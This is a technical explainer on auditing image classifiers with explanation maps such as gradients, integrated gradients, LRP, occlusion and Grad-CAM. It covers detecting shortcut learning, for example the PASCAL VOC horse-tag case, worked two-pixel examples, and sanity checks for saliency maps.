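# Using Explanation Maps to Audit a Classifier Before Deployment

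## Why test accuracy can hide reliance on an artefact

An explanation map is a picture that scores how much each part of an input contributes to one output of a model. Researchers also call it a saliency map, relevance map, attribution map or heatmap, and they call the procedure that computes it an attribution method. Developers of image classifiers use these maps before deployment to check whether a classifier relies on the features they want it to use or on something else that happens to accompany the right answer in their data. Accuracy on held-out test data, the usual measure of quality, often does not show which it relies on.

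A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as horse or no horse, healthy tissue or tumour. Developers collect labelled examples and divide them, usually at random, into three splits. They fit the model's parameters on the training split and use the validation split to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide when to stop training. They leave the test split untouched until the end, then use it to measure the accuracy they report. This guards well against memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on the test split.

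Testing on a randomly chosen split does not guard against artefacts. Data carry traces of how people made or collected them, such as a photographer's watermark, a metal token that one hospital places on its X-rays, or a ruler beside a skin lesion. Such a trace is an artefact when it has no proper bearing on the label. If it appears more often with one class than with another, the data contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but may fail in use. Random division spreads the artefact over the training, validation and test splits in roughly the same proportions, so a rule that exploits it works as well on the test split as it did in training.

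Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their training pictures showed stars only in the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. A small network easily sorted new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three score well as long as the test pictures follow the same pattern, so test accuracy cannot show which rule the network uses. Most people would say the classifier is supposed to use shape, but nothing in the training data indicates that.

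### A classifier that reads only the tag

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and a small tag appears on 98% of the class B images and 2% of the class A images. A classifier that ignores everything except the tag, answering B when it is present and A when it is absent, is right on 98% of each class. It therefore scores 98% on any test set collected like the training set.

On a balanced test set, where half of each class carries the tag, the same classifier scores 50%, no better than chance. Splitting the images into groups shows where the errors are. A group is the set of examples that share a class and either all have the artefact or all lack it.

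| Group | Share of ordinary test set | Share of balanced test set | Tag-reader's answer | Accuracy in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no tag | 49% | 25% | A | 100% |
| Class A, tag | 1% | 25% | B | 0% |
| Class B, no tag | 1% | 25% | A | 0% |
| Class B, tag | 49% | 25% | B | 100% |

The two rare combinations are the minority groups, and the tag-reader misclassifies every image in them. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%.

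Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set, and the two minority groups together make up 2% of the ordinary test set. A model that went from getting all of their images wrong to getting them all right would gain two points. A second classifier that uses the intended feature and misclassifies 5% of the images in every group would score 95% on both test sets. On the ordinary one, that is three points below the tag-reader's 98%, so a team that selects by test accuracy would deploy the tag-reader. A larger test set from the same source would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 98% more precise.

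Trained networks can have high average test accuracy but much lower accuracy on examples that break the usual pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds so that bird and background usually matched. A standard network reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. On a task about hair colour in celebrity portraits, where blond men were rare, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

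Those numbers are from 2019, but newer work has found the same problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used the same 98% and 2% design as the example above, with 800 training and 200 validation images per task, and kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. In one task the network had to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark in the corner was mostly opaque on smiling faces and mostly transparent on the others. The network scored 94.0% in validation, 51.3% on a balanced test set and 7.3% on its worst group. In a second task it had to find breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals whose images differ in colour, and the three figures were 99.0%, 55.3% and 9.2%. Networks did better when the misleading feature was harder to pick up. When the task was to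 recognise blond hair and the misleading feature was the person's sex, accuracy averaged over the four groups was 72.7% and worst-group accuracy was 38.2%. Delzer and Bender connect this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to prefer the feature that is easiest to fit.

The problem would have been hard to catch with ordinary statistics in their experiment. On most tasks the networks classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, because each minority group had only eight training images, few enough for a network to memorise. Worst-group accuracy on the training split would therefore have looked perfect. The validation split had only two images per minority group, so accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The scarcity was deliberate, to imitate medical data, and a larger dataset would give steadier figures.

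Even with a bigger collection, nobody can compute worst-group accuracy without knowing which images carry the artefact, and so without already suspecting it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) merged 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a COVID-19 collection, and trained a classifier on top of a large pretrained medical image model. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier was right on every scan from the older set, but in the COVID-19 collection it raised a false alarm on 40% of the COVID-negative scans. Anyone without a record of the sources would have seen only the 88.6%. An attribution method, which needed no such record, showed that the pretrained model treated COVID-19 scans as similar because of text printed on them.

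### The horse images of PASCAL VOC 2007

The best-known case of this kind comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reported it first. The familiar version comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), in which largely the same group used it as the opening example of a wider study.

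The researchers compared two classifiers. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures local texture and edges at many points of the image, combines the measurements into one long list of numbers, and applies a linear rule to that list. The second was a deep neural network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and then adapted to the PASCAL classes. The benchmark uses average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that do not. Across all 20 classes, the network scored 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. The network led by more than 24 points on sheep, but the two were almost level on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%. Judged by these scores alone, the Fisher vector classifier was weak at recognising sheep but good at recognising horses.

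The researchers then computed explanation maps for both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score back through the model to the pixels. The network's maps put most of the score on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps put most of it in the lower left corner of the picture. In that corner, the researchers found a small text tag naming the source of the photograph. They found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images in the dataset. Apparently no one had noticed the tags before, even though the benchmark had been in use for most of a decade.

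Only a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, compared with 98% in the worked example, so a classifier that read only the tag would have missed most of the horses. Many of the remaining horse photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the maps highlighted hurdles and obstacles. The Fisher vector classifier's score of 80.45% therefore depended on several features of the collection, including the tag.

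At this stage the researchers had only a suspicion. A map divides up the score for one picture according to the rules of one attribution method, so a bright corner does not establish that changing the corner would change the answer. To test this, they edited the pictures. The longer preprint of the study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), shows the results in its appendix. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The bright patch in the corner of its map vanished, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's answer and map hardly changed. The researchers also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in the original picture but found one after the tag was added.

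The edits carry the weight of the proof, because each changed a single thing and left everything else in place. The meadow may have made the car picture a little more horse-like to begin with, but it was present in both versions, so it cannot account for the switch by itself. What the edits could not have done is start the investigation. Someone had to know which few pixels to cut, in a collection that nobody reads through image by image, and the map supplied that. (The published edits cover a handful of pictures. They show that the tag can decide an answer, and leave open how many answers it decided across the benchmark.)

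The preprint offers two plausible reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the network did not, but it tests neither separately. The Fisher vector design divides each image into regions, including four quadrants, and keeps a separate set of numbers for each. If a tag always appears in the same corner, one of those sets describes little else. The network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, and had features that respond to the shape of the animal.

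Large-scale pretraining does not make a model safe. The same network used the padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet and found that several had class outputs that reliably separated images with a Chinese watermark from those without. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with their captions, scored pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When they put the logo on every image in a truck-sorting task, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

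Lapuschkin and colleagues named this behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in people's posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). The key evidence was that Hans failed when his questioners did not know the answer, a test that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses alongside the case of the tagged photographs. In machine learning, Clever Hans behaviour, also called shortcut learning, means getting correct answers from a spurious correlation.

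### The decisions an audit serves

Bach and colleagues ended their 2015 paper by suggesting using maps while collecting data and selecting models. If a classifier relies on the wrong features, they proposed selecting another model or extending the dataset so that the artefact no longer helps. The third possible outcome of an audit is to go ahead with deployment.

A team can deploy the model if the maps and follow-up tests indicate that it relies on the intended features, or if an artefact changes too few answers to matter for the planned use. The team must judge how few that is for each use, and the limit should be stricter for a tumour detector than for a classifier that sorts photo albums.

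The team can choose another model. This was easy for the horse photographs, because the network matched the Fisher vector classifier on horses and beat it overall. The choice is harder when the model that uses the artefact has the better test score, as the tag-reader does, scoring 98% against 95%. The team then has to give up measured accuracy for accuracy it expects in use, and it needs evidence strong enough to justify that.

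The team can instead change the data, which is the natural choice when every candidate has picked up the same artefact. For the horses, it could remove the tags, add untagged horse photographs, or put tags on pictures of other things. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) argues for changing the data because a cleaned dataset also keeps the shortcut out of later models. If the team only swaps the model, the next classifier it trains on the tagged photographs may well learn the tag again.

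## Computing an explanation map

Two attribution methods can give different maps of the same picture for the same model, often without either map being wrong. When a model is more complicated than a weighted sum, "contribution" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and each method uses one of these definitions.

If a model computes a weighted sum $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, feature $i$ adds exactly $w_ix_i$ to the result. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts its account of LRP from this case. A neural network chains many weighted sums together and passes most of them through a function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The amount one pixel adds then depends on the values of the others.

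A network with two pixels is enough to show the differences:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2$$

For the picture $x=(2,1)$, the hidden units (the network's intermediate values) are $h_1=4$ and $h_2=3$. The score for the class "horse" is therefore $f=7$.

### Methods based on the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes:

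$$g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A small increase in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ by the same amount and $h_2$ by twice as much, so the gradient for $x_1$ is 1 + 2 = 3. The same increase in $x_2$ raises $h_1$ by twice as much and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount, so the gradient for $x_2$ is 2 − 1 = 1. The scores are therefore (3, 1). Computing them takes one forward pass, in which the network computes its output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients from the output back to the pixels. The team needs the model's weights, in software that can compute gradients. The resulting map has a score for every pixel. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), raw gradient maps tend to be noisy.

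Gradient scores show which pixels would change the class score if altered slightly. They do not divide the current score among the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, states that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an extreme case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave out the only feature the output depends on. Because of this effect, called saturation, a classifier that is already certain of "horse" because of a tag may respond very little to small changes in the tag.

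Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i g_i$, which takes almost no extra computation. In the example this gives (6, 1), which does add up to 7 because the network has no biases (the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums). Saturation remains a problem, since a pixel with a zero gradient still gets a score of zero, whatever its value.

Sundararajan and colleagues got round saturation with integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a picture that stands for the absence of any signal, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual picture:

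$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the saturated function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the two-pixel network, both hidden units are active all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the gradient stays at (3, 1) and integrated gradients also give (6, 1).

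Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and taking more steps if they do not. An auditor should always run this check, because it takes almost no extra computation.

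### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each supplied, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Write $z_{ij}$ for what unit $i$ supplies to unit $j$ (its value times the connecting weight) and $R_j$ for the share of the score that has arrived at unit $j$, its relevance. The basic rule is

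$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

In the example, $h_1$ receives 4 of the 7 and $h_2$ receives 3. Both pixels supplied 2 to $h_1$, so each gets 2 back. Pixel $x_1$ supplied 4 to $h_2$ and pixel $x_2$ supplied −1, so they get those amounts back. The totals are 6 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

This equals gradient times input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the equality as a known result for ReLU networks without biases, provided that one such rule applies at every layer. With biases, the methods give different results. If $h_1$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)$, the output falls to 6. Gradient times input still gives (6, 1), which sums to 7, while basic LRP and integrated gradients from zero both give (5.5, 0.5), which sums to 6.

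The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If one input supplies 100 and another −99, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator to prevent this:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\big)}R_j$$

The drawback is that some relevance is lost during propagation. With $\varepsilon=1$ at the two hidden units, the scores become (4.6, 0.85), which add up to 1.55 less than the original 7. A very small $\varepsilon$ gives almost exactly the basic scores.

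The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z^+_{i'j}}+\beta\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z^-_{i'j}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the rule ignores negative contributions. Nothing changes at $h_1$, but at $h_2$ all 3 points go to $x_1$, because $x_2$ made no positive contribution there. The result is (5, 2). The score of $x_2$ doubles from 1 to 2 because the map no longer counts its negative contribution to $h_2$. Such a map tends to look clean and shows how the score divides among the features that supported it, but it cannot show evidence against the class.

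In practice, people use different rules for different layers. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained tumour detectors on tissue images and used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=1$ for the final layer and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ for the layers before it. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, present Zennit, a package that assigns a rule to each layer by its type. They note that other software often offers only the epsilon rule or gradient times input and calls it LRP. Stating that LRP was used is therefore not enough to determine how a map was computed. The 2015 paper defines the method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

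LRP takes as little compute as a gradient, with one forward and one backward pass, and scores every pixel. It needs more access to the model, because the software must reach every layer and have a suitable rule for it. Some layers need rewriting first. For instance, Zennit temporarily merges batch normalisation, a rescaling step found in many networks, into the neighbouring layer.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. The two-pixel network shows how. For pixel values that are never negative, the following network gives the same output as the original on every picture:

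$$k_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+x_2),\qquad k_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-2x_1),\qquad f=k_1+k_2$$

The alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0 now gives (6, 1) instead of (5, 2). Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion depend only on the function, so their scores stay the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that scores without this property may carry information about the architecture. This objection is fair when a team compares LRP maps of two different models, because part of the difference may come from how the networks are built. It matters less when checking whether most of one model's score falls on a corner tag.

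### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

Occlusion skips the inside of the network altogether. It covers a patch $p$ of the picture with a fixed value and records how far the score drops:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }p\text{ covered})$$

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $f$ from 7 to 2, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 6, so the scores are (5, 1). Gradient times input gave $x_1$ a score of 6 because it assumes the slope at the picture stays the same all the way down to zero. But $h_2$ reaches zero before $x_1$ does, and the ReLU stops it from going any lower. Occlusion measures the actual drop, though its scores need not add up to the output. It can also miss redundant evidence. If a picture has two tags and either is enough for "horse", covering one at a time changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

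Occlusion needs only a model's outputs, so it works even when a vendor offers the model only as a service. However, it is slow, because moving a 16-pixel patch across a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 729 forward passes. The resulting map also shows little detail smaller than the patch.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, needs a grid of positions, so the two-pixel network cannot illustrate it. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. Each channel is a small grid of numbers that records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of each channel $A^k$ to get a weight for that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

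$$a_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_kA^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Computing the map takes a forward pass and only part of a backward pass. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the picture, and the smooth result looks more detailed than it is.

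The coarseness matters for small artefacts. Hägele and colleagues put a 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every tumour image, each 200 pixels wide. The network reached 100% test accuracy, and LRP maps assigned the relevance to that corner. They argue that a map coarser than the square may fail to pinpoint it.

| Method | Scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ | What a score measures | Passes through the network | Access needed | Finest detail |
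|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | Effect of a slight change | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | Pixel |
| Gradient times input | (6, 1) | Share of the output if the local slope held down to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (6, 1) | Share of the change from baseline to picture | 20–300 of each | Gradients | Pixel |
| LRP, basic rule | (6, 1) | Share of the output, divided layer by layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every layer | Pixel |
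| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (5, 2) | Share of the output among supporting contributions | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every layer | Pixel |
| Occlusion by zero | (5, 1) | Drop when the pixel or patch is covered | 1 forward per patch | Outputs only | Patch |
| Grad-CAM | n/a | Support for the class in a region | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | One inner layer | Cell of that layer |

All the methods in the example rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, but they can disagree more on larger networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only when the methods share the same baseline and other choices. Agreement can also be uninformative. Basic LRP and gradient times input are the same calculation in a network without biases, so a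 team that has computed one map learns nothing new from the other.

The methods date from about 2013 to 2017 but are still current. Delzer and Bender name LRP and integrated gradients among the important ones. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of LRP for transformers, which lack the convolutional layers that Grad-CAM uses. Checking whether a given map reflects what the model has learned requires separate tests.

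### Settings that change the map

A team also has to decide which output to explain. Most classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities with a softmax, a function that makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. Suppose the example network has a second class with the score $3x_1$, which is 6 here. The probability of "horse" depends only on the difference between the two class scores, and the gradient of that difference is (0, 1). A gradient map of the probability would therefore leave out $x_1$, even though it accounts for 6 of the 7 points of the horse score. A map of the raw score would highlight $x_1$, even though small changes in $x_1$ don't affect the choice between the two classes. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores because a probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. That is a sensible default, but where two classes are easy to confuse,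 the team should also explain the difference between their scores.

The baseline can hide an artefact completely. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_i-x'_i$, so a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. If 2 is white, a white baseline (2, 2) gives scores of (0, −1), so the bright pixel $x_1$, which scored 6 from a black baseline, now scores zero. Similarly, a black baseline removes black lettering and black scanner borders from the map. Covering a black border with a black patch leaves it unchanged, so that test cannot show whether the classifier relies on the border. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black for object recognition because a black image contains no objects. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always the wrong choice for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. Sarpong and Commey's advice is better for finding artefacts, and computing the maps from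 two quite different baselines is safer still. The team should also check what an input of zero represents in its software. If the software subtracts the average image before passing a picture to the network, an input of all zeros represents the average image, not a black one.

Some methods discard the sign of a score. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, which show that a pixel matters but not whether it counts for or against the class. Grad-CAM and the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0 drop negative evidence. For the classifier that reads only the tag and answers B when it is present, the tag is evidence against class A, so a map for A that keeps only positive scores may not show it. Hägele and colleagues kept both signs and coloured evidence for cancer red and evidence against it blue. Adding scores across colour channels can also hide evidence. If a pixel's red, green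 and blue values score 5, 0 and −5, their sum is 0 and the pixel doesn't show up on a signed map. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this by taking the largest absolute value of the three.

Before displaying a map, software usually divides it by its highest score. When it does this for each image separately, every map has a pixel of full brightness, and a tag that contributes 0.06 in one picture looks the same as a tag that contributes 6 in another. An auditor who pages through such maps will overestimate how much the tag matters. To compare their maps, Hägele and colleagues divided them all by the maximum over the whole set, but with this method a single extreme picture can make all the others look empty. It helps to look at both versions and to use the original scores for any counts.

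Smoothing makes noisy maps readable. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients from many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and needs one forward and one backward pass per copy. With too much noise, the map shows how the model behaves on noisy pictures, which may differ from how it behaves on the original. Blurring a finished map can spread a 5-by-5-pixel mark so thinly that it no longer stands out from the background.

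The colour scale can mislead. Suppose the scores in a map run from −1 to 6 and the software stretches a blue-white-red scale between these extremes. White then stands for 2.5, and a pixel with a score of 1 appears blue, which wrongly suggests evidence against the class. A map with both positive and negative scores needs its neutral colour at zero. This mistake is easy to correct, because Zennit and similar tools let the user change the colours without recomputing the map.

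Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that covers these settings, including any clipping, thresholding or recolouring. An audit team would do well to fix them before looking at the first map, because otherwise it may unintentionally choose settings that make the suspicious patch faint.

### Features that share the same pixels

A pixel map has one score per pixel, so it can locate a tag in a corner but cannot separate two features in the same place. In the tissue images that Delzer and Bender used, colour differed between hospitals, and a colour cast affects every cell in an image. If the map highlights the cells, the network may be using their shape, as intended, or their colour. A finer map would not help, because the same pixels carry both features.

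*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that estimates age from faces. The explanation maps for three people all highlighted the eyes. Closer analysis indicated that the network was responding to large irises and round eyes in a child, visible eyebrows and more of the white of the eye in a young adult, and wrinkles in a person over 60.

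The network's hidden layers hold information that the pixel map lacks. LRP assigns relevance to every hidden unit, so a team can stop at an inner layer and rank its channels by relevance. Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation (CRP) continues to the pixels but lets relevance flow only through channels that the user selects. In the two-pixel network, the basic rule gives (2, 2) when restricted to $h_1$ and (4, −1) when restricted to $h_2$. These sum to the ordinary map, (6, 1). If $h_1$ responded to colour and $h_2$ to shape, the auditor could see that colour accounts for 4 of the 7 points, which the ordinary map alone does not show.

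The auditor still has to find out what a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues search the dataset for the pictures in which the channel had the most relevance for the class, and crop them to the relevant parts. They prefer relevance to activation, the usual criterion, because a channel can respond strongly to a picture without affecting the answer. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head, but did not show whether the colour or the shape of the eye and the red stripe mattered. With CRP they found channels that responded to red spots and to black eyes on the head, and others that responded to dots on the body. The dotted texture contributed most. They can also draw a concept atlas, which labels each region of the picture with its most relevant channel.

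For the tissue images, a team could look up the example pictures for the highest-ranked channels. If one channel's examples all had the tint of a single hospital but showed cells of every shape, that channel may well be responding to the colour cast.

CRP can only separate features that the network represents in separate channels. A channel may respond to colour and shape together, and a single feature may be spread over many channels. In the rewired two-pixel network, for example, the basic LRP map is also (6, 1), but all the relevance passes through $k_1$, so CRP has nothing to separate. Naming the channels also takes judgement, and Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" reflect their own reading of the example pictures. An auditor who names a channel "stain colour" has a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the colour in the images.

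## Checking that the map reflects the model and not only the picture

An edge detector uses a fixed formula, with no classifier or training data, to mark the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply. Its output for a photograph of a bird traces the bird, so anyone who expects a bird classifier to use the bird could take that outline for a convincing explanation map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge-detector outputs with maps from several attribution methods and found some of them strikingly similar. An auditor therefore has to check whether a map would have looked much the same whatever the model had learned. If it would, a bright watermark in the map is not evidence that the model uses the watermark.

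### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed destroying what a network has learned and checking whether its maps change. They tested this on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and on several small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map of the same picture at each step. By the last step no learned weights remained, so a map that stayed the same throughout could not have depended on anything the network had learned.

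In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if the map of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it never explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

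Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, even when the weights were fully randomised. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which produces crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

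Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks had random weights, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The two-pixel network used earlier to compare attribution methods shows how both results can be true. Its output is $h_1+h_2$, and gradient times input gives (6, 1). Suppose randomisation changes the output to $-0.5h_1+0.8h_2$, so the scores become (2.2, −1.8). Pixel $x_1$ still has the larger absolute score, so an unsigned comparison of ranks shows no change, although $x_2$ has switched from evidence for the class to evidence against it.

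The outlines remain partly because the gradient is multiplied by the pixel values, and the product shows the shapes in the picture even when the gradient is random. Convolution also preserves outlines. In a plain area of the picture, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient hardly varies from one pixel to the next. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with one convolutional layer and suggested that something similar may apply to deeper networks.

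### Disputes over the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected almost immediately in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo's group. They traced their method's apparent failure to two choices in the analysis: dropping the signs and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit picture. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for every possible network, and two maps that share so many zeros will correlate strongly whatever the other pixels score. When Sundararajan and Taly left the black pixels out, the unsigned correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two sets of random numbers that are each multiplied by the same picture. With the signs kept, it dropped to zero. They added that this does not show that the maps are trustworthy.

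Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had biased the test. A digit picture contains only a digit, so maps from an untrained network and correct maps from a trained one will both highlight it, and will look alike even if the attribution method is sound. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The untrained network's maps highlighted both halves, while the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as easily as the plain gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map must depend on the model, but they think this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

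The most damaging criticism of the randomisation test concerns its scoring. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a map of random noise would score almost perfectly, because it has nothing in common with the map before randomisation. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient maps pass. For comparison, Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found influential patches much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, despite doing worse on the randomisation test.

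Binder and colleagues also showed that a correct map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so the lake should score low before and after someone randomises the top of the network. This argument no longer holds once randomisation reaches the bottom of the network. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When the researchers randomised a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores, and the maps barely changed. Most of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the matter, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. They recommend using the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all, and not to rank methods.

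LRP has two weaknesses here. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which a bird's structure is still visible after several blocks of weights have been randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, 2020) reports that the alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0 gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "dog" on a picture containing both animals. The second weakness is worse, because if the maps for two classes are the same, they cannot show which class a tag supports.

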